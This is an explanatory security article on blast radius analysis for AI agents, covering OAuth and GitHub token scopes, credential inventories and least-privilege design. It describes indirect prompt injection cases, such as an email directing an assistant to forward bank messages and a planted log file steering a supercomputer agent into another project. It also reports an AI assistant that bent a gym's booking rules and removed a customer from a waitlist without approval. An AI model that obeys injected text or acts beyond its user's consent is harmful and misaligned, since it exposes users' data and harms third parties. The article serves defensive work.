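# Blast radius analysis of AI agents: what a hijacked agent could do with its tools and credentials

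## What the analysis asks and why it assumes the agent is hijacked

Blast radius analysis is a computer security method for working out how much damage an attacker could do through an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading mail, querying a database or running code, and other software carries them out. The analyst assumes that the agent is hijacked, meaning that an attacker already controls its choice of actions. How the attacker gained control does not matter at this stage. The analyst then goes through the agent's tools and credentials to find its blast radius, which is everything they would let the attacker read, change, send or reach before someone intervenes.

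The phrase "blast radius" comes from explosives, and cloud engineers used it for outages and leaked passwords before anyone applied it to language models.

The analysis produces a list of worst outcomes. Each entry names the tool through which the harm would happen, the credential that would make another system accept the request, and the limit that would stop it, or notes that there is none. For example, an attacker could copy every salary record through the reporting tool, because the tool's database account can read the whole payroll table and nothing caps the number of rows. An entry that only said "an attacker could leak personnel data" would be too vague to show readers what to change.

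### How an agent acts on other systems

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program around it and supplies a list of tools, which are functions that act on other systems. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the program runs the function, adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done. Because the program acts on the model's output, the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out.

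The system that receives a tool's request checks it for a credential, which is a token, key or password accepted as proof of authority. The program surrounding the model usually holds the credential and attaches it to each request, so the model may never see it. This prevents the model from copying the credential into a reply, but it does little against a hijack, because anyone who steers the model's choice of tool can use that tool's credential. Each credential also ties its requests to a principal, which may be the user, a service account (a non-human account with its own permissions) or an identity created for the agent.

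### Connecting an assistant to a mailbox

Many agents get their credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a user without learning the user's password. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. Suppose a user called Ana wants to connect this assistant to her mailbox.

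Ana presses a button, and the assistant sends her browser to the mail provider's sign-in page with a list of scopes. A scope is a label, such as "read mail" or "send mail", that limits the kinds of request a token allows. Ana signs in and approves the requested access on a consent screen. The provider sends her browser back with a short-lived code, which the assistant's server exchanges for an access token and, usually, a refresh token. The server sends the access token with every request to the mailbox. This token often expires after about an hour. The refresh token lets the server get new access tokens without asking Ana again, sometimes for months, until it expires or someone revokes it.

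So Ana consents once to a category of requests. When the assistant later asks to forward a message, the provider checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers sending. It cannot check whether Ana wanted that message sent to that address.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.1 and the authorization scheme of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, issue bearer tokens by default. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so what a thief gets depends on how long the token lasts and how much it covers. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds that A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate, sets no strict expiry for tokens used in sensitive operations, and that its tokens typically carry more privilege than the work requires. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) gives the example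 of a calendar tool that holds full administrator access to a company's Google Workspace, when calendar scopes would have been enough. An attacker who hijacks the agent could then use the tool's credentials to reach email and stored files. The paper attributes such excess access partly to developers who ask for permissions they might need later.

Now suppose that Ana's assistant uses a plugin that can search, read and send mail, and that its token has a scope for full access to the mailbox. Part of the analysis would look like this:

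| Worst outcome | Tool | Credential | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker reads years of Ana's mail | Search and read | Ana's token, full mailbox scope | None |
| The attacker forwards it to an outside address | Send | The same token | None: messages leave without approval |
| The attacker deletes the mailbox | None in the plugin | The same token would permit it | The plugin has no delete function; this does not stop someone who steals the token |

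The assistant's job is to summarise mail, which requires nothing in the second row. The third row depends on a restriction that applies only while the attacker works through the plugin.

### Prompt injection

A stranger may be able to hijack Ana's assistant by sending her an email. The model receives the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the body of the email as one stretch of text. If the email contains an instruction to find messages about her bank and forward them, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the attacker puts the instruction in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, a document or a support ticket. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected instruction can ask for something ordinary that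 no safety policy forbids, such as forwarding an email.

The systems that a hijacked agent accesses may not detect the attack. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, describes an agent that has to find out why a job failed in project A. Instructions planted in a log file lead the agent to read project B, which its user also has permission to open. The attacker has not stolen a password or gained extra privileges. The operating system may record only permitted activity by that user, because the agent exceeded its task but not its user's permissions, and conventional access controls do not usually encode tasks.

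### The case for assuming that the attack succeeds

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, explains why developers should not expect a complete fix for prompt injection. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over that text, but David C regards all of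 these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one.

His wording is more careful than some retellings. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and he presents the stronger claim, that the risk cannot be mitigated at all, as something he would argue. His argument is based on how current models work. It is not a proof, and a different kind of model could change the answer. But a team deploying an agent today has to plan around today's models, and the argument is strong enough for that.

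He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. If the deputy will always be confusable, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and designers should focus more on limiting that than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant would have no privileged tools while reading mail from strangers. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

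According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 list also advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

The analysis therefore counts only enforced limits, which are restrictions applied outside the model that hold whatever the model outputs, such as a token without the "send mail" scope. An instruction telling the assistant never to forward mail doesn't count, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

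One reasonable objection is that some agents are hard to hijack, so assuming that every agent has been hijacked overstates the danger. The incident record gives this objection some support. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP acknowledges prompt injection would not make its top ten if raw incident counts decided the ranking. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, which means fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were simply rare.

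The difficulty of a single attempt can also mislead. Suppose a defence lets through one malicious email in a thousand. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a thousand emails has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Against a defence that lets through one in ten, ten emails give roughly the same odds. The better defence is still worth having because it makes the attacker fail far more often, which is why David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. But it does not justify leaving the second row of Ana's table as it is.

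The more basic reply is that the analysis does not estimate how likely a hijack is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, and blast radius analysis estimates only impact. Likelihood has to be estimated by testing, and the possible impact helps decide how thorough that testing should be. The objection does apply to anyone who reads the list of worst outcomes as a forecast. An agent that reads only text written by its own operators may have the same blast radius as one that reads mail from strangers, but it would be a mistake to treat the two as equally urgent.

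The list is useful even without prompt injection. An attacker might compromise a tool instead, and sometimes an agent does harm with no attacker involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. It was able to remove the customer because the booking system accepted its requests.

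### Excessive agency

OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, regardless of what made the model malfunction. OWASP traces it to three causes.

Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do more than the task requires. This can happen when a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a ready-made plugin that can also modify and delete them, or when a team replaces a plugin during development and forgets to remove the old one. Excessive permissions means that the credential behind a tool allows more than the tool needs. A tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records, or a tool meant to open one user's files might use a privileged account that can open everyone's. Excessive autonomy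 means that a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check, such as when an agent deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

Ana's assistant has all three problems, and OWASP gives a remedy for each: a plugin that can only read, an OAuth session with a read-only scope, and a rule that the user reviews each draft and presses "send" herself. Removing the send function stops a hijacked agent from sending mail, but someone who stole the token could still send it. The read-only scope stops both. Manual review depends on Ana checking each draft carefully, which she may not do when she is busy. OWASP also recommends logging and limits on how many messages the tool may send in a given time, but notes that these reduce the damage and do not prevent it.

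Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, described it as the risk for which expert judgment most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity supports the project and has an interest in the subject, but if he is right about the data, there is stronger evidence for limiting what agents can do than for the ranking of prompt injection.

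### What the Five Eyes agencies advise on privilege

The fullest government statement on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. According to the guidance, the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. The guidance uses the term "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent gains more access than its function needs, even if the cause is an ordinary configuration mistake. Its examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

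One of their scenarios shows how such access builds up. An organisation sets up a procurement agent and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only at the first deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and can do everything the agent can, including modify contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate in the audit logs because they carry a trusted identity. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why an analyst cannot estimate the harm from how important the compromised tool appears.

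The agencies therefore advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the privileges its task requires. Organisations should also check authorisation at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked. They should replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and require credentials issued at the moment of use for high-impact actions. Attackers can steal tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

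The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend stricter limits than many deployments apply. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out Ana's assistant, since most people's mail contains some sensitive material. The agencies also recommend twice that organisations limit an agent's "blast radius", but they don't define the term or explain how to work it out from the agent's tools and credentials.

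## Listing every tool and credential the agent holds

The analysis starts with an inventory of every tool the agent can call and every credential it can use. Whoever hijacks the agent gets all of them, including any the organisation has forgotten, so a missing entry makes the blast radius look smaller than it is. The analyst gives each combination of tool and credential its own row. For example, a tool that can log in to a database under either of two accounts gets two rows, because the worst outcome may be very different for each account.

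### An example: the retailer's support agent

A fictional retailer runs an agent that handles customer email. The agent reads messages in a shared mailbox, looks up the customer's record, issues refunds and sends replies. Support staff can also open a session and ask it questions, which it answers by searching the company wiki and the web. Ben, a support manager, set the agent up and connected the mailbox through his own account.

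| Tool | Credential | Principal | Enforced limit on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox: read and send | Ben's OAuth token | Ben | None |
| Customer database: read and write | Database service account's key | Database service account | 100 records |
| Refunds | Payments service account's key | Payments service account | $500 |
| Wiki search | Token issued on behalf of the employee in session | That employee | None |
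| Web fetch, from a cloud container | None for the fetch itself, but the container has a service account attached | The container's service account | None |

The customer database contains 200,000 records. The servers that run the tools limit each tool to 60 calls a minute. The retailer takes 30 minutes to detect a hijack and revoke the agent's access.

Thirty minutes would be fast for a real company. Delinea, which sells identity security software, asked IT and security leaders about the last time an AI tool or agent accessed data outside its intended scope. Respondents often said they took a day or longer to notice, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Some could revoke credentials at once but needed more time to end the agent's session.

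### What to record

A full record has seven fields. For the mailbox tool, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Search, read and send functions on the mail server |
| Credential | OAuth refresh token, kept in the agent's secret store |
| Principal | Ben |
| Scopes | Read mail, send mail |
| Expiry | Access token: one hour. Refresh token: no fixed date |
| Owner | Ben |
| Enforced limits | 60 calls a minute, applied by the tool's server. No limit on recipients |

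The credential field records where the secret is stored, never the secret itself, because an inventory full of working keys would be worth stealing. The scopes field alone doesn't show what a token permits, because that also depends on the principal's rights and the mailbox's own rules. The analyst also notes which system applies each limit. For example, the database tool's server applies the cap of 100 records, so the cap would not stop someone who stole the service account's key. Similarly, the lack of a delete function in Ana's plugin would not stop someone who stole her token.

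The owner is the person who can confirm whether the agent still needs the access and can arrange to remove it. Ben is both owner and principal for the mailbox. When the principal is a service account, the row also needs the name of a person who can explain why the account exists.

The support agent acts as five different principals, and such mixtures are common. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals how their organisations identify an agent when it acts. Forty-three per cent used a shared or generic service account, 36 per cent gave the agent its own identity, 31 per cent let it operate as a human user, and 12 per cent were unsure, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). The answers overlap because many organisations use several methods. An analyst therefore has to establish the principal for each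 row separately.

Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* also recommends noting whether customers, partners or other outsiders can interact with the agent. For example, anyone with an email address can send text to the retailer's agent. This information helps estimate how likely a hijack is, and it takes little extra work to collect while listing tools and credentials.

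### Where to look

The agent's configuration lists the tools its program offers to the model, but there may be more than one configuration. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, reports in *The Agentic Pulse* that an agent running on an employee's own computer has over ten configuration files on average, some global and some specific to a project. Other agents run inside project trackers, sales software and automation services. Nudge Security, another vendor, found that the median organisation with any agents had seven, and that more than half of these organisations had them on two or more platforms, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Each platform may have its own administration console and way of assigning permissions.

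If a tool comes from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, the agent's configuration may name only the server. The analyst gets the list of tools by sending the server a `tools/list` request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, the server may split its reply into pages. Each page except the last comes with a cursor, which the analyst sends back to get the next page. The reply may also depend on the credential sent with the request, so the analyst should use the agent's own credential rather than an administrator's. The list can change later without anyone editing the agent's configuration. Tool names are unique only within a server, so the inventory needs the server's name beside each tool.

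Some servers add many tools to the listing. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official registry that users install through one common package system. The 195 that started had a median of eight tools, but one had 300. An analyst who approved that server for one tool would have to account for the other 299.

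A tool listing gives names, descriptions and the format of inputs and outputs. It has no field for the credential that the server uses, so the analyst has to examine how the organisation deployed the server. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, makes the related point that registry entries and source code cannot show how a running server enforces access control.

The system that issued an OAuth token usually has a record of it. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, Google Workspace logs each time someone authorises an outside application to access account data. Google also explains how an administrator can search for grants of a particular scope. If the retailer used Google Workspace, a search for the scope that allows sending mail should find Ben's grant. The search cannot find a grant older than the surviving log, so the analyst should also check the connected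 applications on the account of everyone who has built or run the agent.

Copying the scopes from the current token is safer than copying them from the original request. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a program that needs an extra scope should also request the scopes it already has, so that it doesn't lose them. A token that started with "read mail" can therefore gain scopes over time without losing any.

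API keys and passwords do not appear in an OAuth console. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security practitioner devansh tells organisations to find out whether their secrets are in environment variables, configuration files or secret managers. The analyst should inspect the running container as well as the source code, because deployment software often inserts secrets only when the container starts, as environment variables or mounted files. The location matters because a tool that can run code or open files may be able to read every secret in its container, including those meant for other tools.

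The service account attached to the retailer's container is easier to miss. On the large cloud platforms, an administrator can attach an account to a machine or container, and programs inside it can request short-lived tokens from a local address. There may be no key in any file, and the tool's description need not mention the account. The web fetch tool needs no credential to open public web pages, so a developer asked which credential it uses could honestly answer "none". The analyst finds the account in the cloud provider's identity settings.

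Some agents pass tasks to other agents. Token Security points out that when sub-agents share an identity with the agent that directs them, each has the full set of permissions. Separate identities do not remove the problem. Arrakis Security found agents in its customers' systems that could pass a task to a second agent that had its own credentials. The first agent then received output that depended on the second agent's permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026).

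Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, gives an invented example in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. A customer writes that they are locked out of an administrator account and gives the account number. An intake agent extracts the number and asks a second agent to reset the password, and neither agent checks whether the sender has any right to the account. The intake agent can trigger the reset without holding a password-reset credential, so an inventory should list each sub-agent as a tool and add separate rows for that sub-agent's tools and credentials. The retailer's agent has no sub-agents.

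### Description, server and credential

An inventory copied from tool descriptions can be wrong because the server may do more than the description mentions, and the credential may permit more than the server does. Suppose that the developer of the retailer's database tool described it before adding the ability to change records:

| Source of information | Database tool |
|---|---|
| Description | "Look up a customer's details" |
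| What the server can do | Read or change up to 100 customer records per call |
| What the credential permits | Everything the database administrator has granted the service account, possibly including other tables |

The inventory needs to record both what the server can do, which matters if someone hijacks the agent, and what the credential permits, which matters if someone steals the key. A tool's description alone isn't enough to establish either.

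Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools' descriptions and code disagree. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and built a program that gathers each tool's code and the functions it calls. The program asks a language model whether the description matches the code, then asks separately whether the two conflict. If the answers are inconsistent, a further query decides. The program flagged 1,907 tools (9.93 per cent), and 35 per cent of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

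The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the unflagged tools were inconsistent. Most tools in the full set were unflagged, so if those error rates held throughout, the program missed more tools than it wrongly flagged. About 13 per cent of the tools with descriptions would then be inconsistent, although five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

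Not all of these mismatches affect the blast radius. The most common kind, at 35.4 per cent of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do, which may frustrate users but gives an attacker nothing. Undeclared functions and side effects are more serious, and side effects made up 24.8 per cent of cases. Shi and colleagues illustrate them with a tool described as searching local files by name. One version also searches cloud storage, another opens the folder's permissions to everyone, and a third uploads the search terms to an outside server.

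MCP also lets a server attach annotations to a tool, such as a read-only label. These help decide when to ask a user for confirmation, but they do not belong in the column for enforced limits. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files, so client programs must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. If a tool has no annotations, the specification's defaults are that it can make destructive changes and contact outside systems.

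That cautious assumption applies to most of the tools Afsar examined, since 58.8 per cent had no annotations. Each server annotated either all of its tools or none. His sample covers only servers that a user installs and runs locally through one package system, so the rate for remotely hosted servers may differ.

The analyst should work from a server's code if the organisation can read it. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that an attacker can do everything the credential permits. That assumption does not cover every risk, because a server can send the data it receives to an outside address without using the credential.

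### How entries go missing and how they turn up

People tend to write inventories from an agent's design documents, which describe the agent as planned. The container's service account may never have been in the plan, and other credentials that were in it still exist after the plan has ended.

Suppose the retailer stops using the agent for email and a developer deletes the mailbox tool from the configuration. This does not revoke Ben's refresh token, and a copy may remain in the secret store. Nudge Security observed that OAuth grants often last long after an employee has stopped using a tool. Stolen grants can do a lot of damage. Drift, an AI chat tool from the company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce systems, and in 2025 thieves used those tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies, according to Help Net Security.

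Agents can also stay enabled after people stop using them. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76 per cent of the enabled ones had not run in 60 days. Some of these may run only quarterly, but 44 per cent had not run in 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without verifying who sent the request. An outsider could use it to start an agent that still had its credentials. Arrakis also found agents connected to services outside their listed integrations, which an inventory based on those lists would miss.

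Staff changes create another kind of omission. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical finance agent that can still read suppliers' bank details after the employee who configured it has left. The retailer would have a similar problem if Ben moved to another department. His token might still work, and the mail logs would show Ben's name whether he or the agent sent a message.

Teams discover some omissions when something breaks. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. The cause took a long time to find because the company had almost no audit records for non-human accounts. The administrator was answering a survey by 1Password, which sells password management software. About a quarter of the developers surveyed put credentials directly into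 scripts or configuration files.

A more reliable method is to build the list twice. The first list starts from the agent's configuration, tool listings and secrets. The second starts from the mail provider, database and cloud platform, and includes every grant, key and service account that could belong to the agent. A credential that appears only in the second list is a candidate for removal, although it may belong to another program. One that appears only in the first may have expired, or the receiving system may have a console that nobody checked. Comparing the owners and principals with the personnel department's list of people who have left or transferred will identify grants like Ben's.

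### Token Security's figures on unused and hard-coded credentials

Token Security's 2026 research covers what the company calls agentic chatbots, which are chat assistants, such as custom GPTs and Microsoft Copilot agents, that users have given access to company systems. The company reports that 65.4 per cent of them have never been used but still have active access. It also reports that 51 per cent of their external actions use hard-coded credentials, meaning keys placed directly in the configuration, instead of OAuth.

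*The Agentic Pulse* attributes its figures to customer environments but gives no sample size, period or method. The company's customers may not resemble other organisations, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. The finding about unused chatbots is consistent with Arrakis's finding about dormant agents, but Arrakis is also a vendor and counted something different. The Cloud Security Alliance ran a separate survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which Token Security paid for and helped to design. It concluded that 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. The other two figures do not come from this survey.

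The 51 per cent figure is the share of actions that use hard-coded keys, not the share of chatbots or companies. Apelblat refers to actions "configured through static credentials", which suggests that the company counted connections and not individual calls. He says people use hard-coded keys because it is faster and because many chatbot builders understand passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

At another company with a similar proportion, an analyst who searched only the OAuth console would miss the credentials behind about half of the chatbots' external actions.

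## Working out what a token really permits

What a token permits depends on the principal's rights and the resource's own rules as well as the scopes in the inventory. An analyst who works out the worst outcomes from scopes alone will therefore include some that cannot happen, and may miss others because many scopes cover more than their names suggest.

### The rule for effective permission

A request succeeds only if the token's scope covers that kind of request, the principal has the right to make it, and the resource's own policy allows it. If S, P and R are the sets of requests that meet each of these conditions in turn, the token's effective permission is the intersection S ∩ P ∩ R. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* gives part of this rule, stating that scopes limit an OAuth token and never add to the permissions that the user already has.

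Ben's token for the retailer's mailbox tool has the scopes "read mail" and "send mail". Suppose Ben can open his own mailbox, the support mailbox and the returns team's mailbox, but the returns mailbox accepts requests only from staff computers, and the agent runs on a server.

| Request made with Ben's token | Scope | Ben's rights | Mailbox's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the support mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
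| Read Ben's own mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Read the returns team's mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |
| Read the finance director's mailbox | Yes | No | No | Fails |
| Delete a message in the support mailbox | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |

The second row is easy to overlook because the inventory lists the tool as "shared mailbox", but the scope "read mail" isn't limited to a particular mailbox. If the tool's server opens only the support mailbox, a hijacked agent cannot read Ben's own mail, but someone who steals the token can.

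The rule applies to each credential separately. When software acts under its own application permissions instead of a user's delegated ones, P is the set of rights assigned to the software. An agent's total access is the union of what its credentials permit. An attacker who hijacks an agent holding both the payments key and Ben's token can use them in turn to open Ben's mail and issue a refund, although neither credential permits both.

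The rule also depends on the receiving system making every check. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists as a common mistake treating the scopes in a token as sufficient, with no authorisation logic on the server. The effective permission on such a server is S, so a "read files" token issued to one employee might open every employee's files.

### What Gmail's scopes include

Google publishes a description of each Gmail scope. Several of the names are misleading.

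| Scope | What it covers | What an attacker gains beyond the obvious |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | The whole archive, and settings such as filters |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail as the user | A free choice of recipients |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail | Sending, although the name suggests only writing |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending mail | Sending, although the name suggests only editing |
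| Full access | All of this, plus permanent deletion | Deletion that bypasses the trash, and access through ordinary mail programs |

The read-only scope has no start date, so it covers messages that arrived years before the user installed the assistant, which can include contracts and identity documents. It also covers new mail, which can include password-reset links for other services, so an attacker who can only read the mailbox may still be able to make changes in those services.

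With `gmail.send` alone, an attacker cannot forward the user's mail, because the token cannot read it. The scope is more dangerous in an agent that has other sources of data. The retailer's agent can look up customer records with the database key, so an attacker could use it to email those records to an outside address. The attacker could also use the agent's emails for fraud, because they would come from a real company account.

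Google puts `gmail.readonly` in its strictest class, "restricted", which can require the developer to pass a security assessment. It puts `gmail.send` in the less strict "sensitive" class. Google defines these classes by how much user data a scope exposes, so they don't rank scopes by the damage an attacker could do through an agent.

One of OWASP's remedies is to have the assistant write drafts and the user press "send". Google's scopes can't enforce this, because every scope on its list that lets an app manage drafts, including `gmail.compose`, also lets it send mail. The developer has to enforce the review by leaving the send function out of the tool, but the token still permits sending.

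Google advises developers to request full access only if their app needs to delete messages immediately and permanently, because narrower scopes cover everything else. Google's *Restricted Scopes* notes that the full-access scope also covers IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the protocols that ordinary mail programs use. Someone who stole Ana's token could connect such a program and copy her whole mailbox without using the assistant's plugin.

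With the less common `gmail.insert` scope, an attacker can add messages to the mailbox, including forged ones that nobody sent. With `gmail.settings.basic`, also less common, an attacker could create a filter that hides security warnings, and the filter would remain after the user revoked the token.

### A classic GitHub token and a fine-grained one

A developer can give an agent access to source code repositories on GitHub with either a classic personal access token or a fine-grained one. A classic token uses broad scopes like those of an OAuth app. For a fine-grained token, the developer selects the repositories and sets read and write permissions separately.

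GitHub's classic `repo` scope covers every public and private repository that the user can access, although its name suggests a single repository. It includes write access to code, and it extends to collaborators and webhooks (web addresses that GitHub notifies when something happens in a repository). It also covers some resources that belong to the user's organisation, such as projects, invitations and team memberships.

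Suppose a developer, Carla, sets up an agent to answer questions about the code in one private repository. She can read 60 private repositories, change code in 25 of them and administer 5. In 10 of the 25, a second person must approve any change to the main branch, which holds the official version of the code.

| What an attacker could do | Classic token with `repo` | Fine-grained token: read one repository's code |
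|---|---|---|
| Read private code | 60 repositories | 1 repository |
| Change code on some branch | 25 repositories | None |
| Change the main branch without approval | 15 repositories | None |
| Add a collaborator or webhook | 5 repositories | None |

The scope is the same throughout the classic token's column. Carla's rights reduce the numbers to 60, 25 and 5, and the approval rule, a resource policy, reduces the 25 to 15. If Carla were promoted and gained administrator rights over all 60 repositories, the attacker could add collaborators to all of them without any change to the token.

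Adding a collaborator could matter more than reading the code. If the attacker gives their own GitHub account access to a repository, revoking Carla's token does not remove that access. A webhook created by the attacker would also keep sending them information about the repository.

Carla could not solve the problem by choosing a narrower classic scope. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* warns that scopes cannot make access to source code read-only, so even products that only need to read code get permission to change it. For example, Sourcegraph, a code-search company, always requests `repo` in its GitHub OAuth integration so that it can read repositories. Sourcegraph notes that with a GitHub App, a newer kind of integration, users' tokens reach only the repositories that the app has explicit access to. GitHub recommends that developers consider building GitHub Apps because they use fine-grained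 permissions instead of scopes.

The `repo` scope does not let an attacker delete an entire repository, which requires `delete_repo` and administrator rights. Changing workflow files, which define automated jobs that GitHub runs, normally requires the `workflow` scope as well. Without it, a token can commit a workflow file only if an identical file exists at the same path on another branch. GitHub cautions that workflow files can expose another token, which may have different scopes, so a token with `workflow` can lead to permissions outside its own scope list.

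The list of scopes on a GitHub token can be shorter than an analyst expects, because GitHub drops any scope that a broader one already includes. A token granted both `user` and `user:email` shows only `user`, so a search of the inventory for `user:email` would miss it, even though the token can read the user's email addresses. An analyst can get the current list by making a harmless request with the token and reading the scopes in a header of GitHub's reply.

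### Where a token works

Scopes usually describe a kind of access, such as reading a calendar, without specifying which service should accept the token. The standard *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, adds a `resource` parameter that does this. The client, the program that wants access, includes the service's address when it asks the authorization server for a token. The authorization server should then restrict the token to that service. This is called audience restriction, and any other service that receives the token should reject it.

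Suppose a client requests one token with the scopes "calendar" and "contacts" for a calendar server and a contacts server. In principle, the request covers both scopes at both servers, which makes four combinations when the client needs only two. If both servers accept the token, whoever controls the calendar server can also take the token it receives and use it at the contacts server. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to request a token for one server at a time and advise authorization servers to remove any scope that server does not need.

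The standard recommends audience restriction but does not require it, and an authorization server may ignore the client's parameter. An analyst should therefore check the token the server actually issued. In a common token format, the `aud` field contains the audience. The restriction has no effect unless the receiving service checks that field.

Audience restriction protects against token theft and against a dishonest or compromised service, but it does little against a hijacked agent, whose program already has a suitable token for each service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires it for servers that use the protocol's authorisation scheme. Clients must name the intended server in each token request, and servers must reject tokens issued for anything else. Servers also must not pass a client's token on to another service.

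The last rule protects limits like those in the retailer's inventory. For example, the wiki tool's server allows 60 searches a minute. If that server forwarded the agent's token to the wiki, the wiki would have to accept that token, and a thief could send it there directly and search as fast as the wiki itself allowed.

### Permissions narrower than a scope

A scope such as "make payments" cannot express a limit of €123.50 to one merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a client send a structured description of the access it wants. The description can include the permitted actions, the service's location, the kinds of data and the identifier of a particular resource. An API can define further fields, such as a payment's amount and recipient. The authorization server shows the user the request, then enforces the user's decision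 together with the service that receives the token.

How a developer groups the fields affects what an attacker can do with the token. If one description lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it permits all four combinations. A client that needs to read contacts and change photos should send two descriptions, one for each. An attacker who obtained the resulting token could not change the contacts.

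For the retailer, such a token could permit a single $40 refund on one order, whereas the payments key the agent now uses accepts a $500 refund on every call. But the narrower token would help only if something outside the model determined which refund to authorise. If the agent could request a token for any refund and the authorization server always issued it, an attacker would use the agent to request a separate token for each fraudulent refund.

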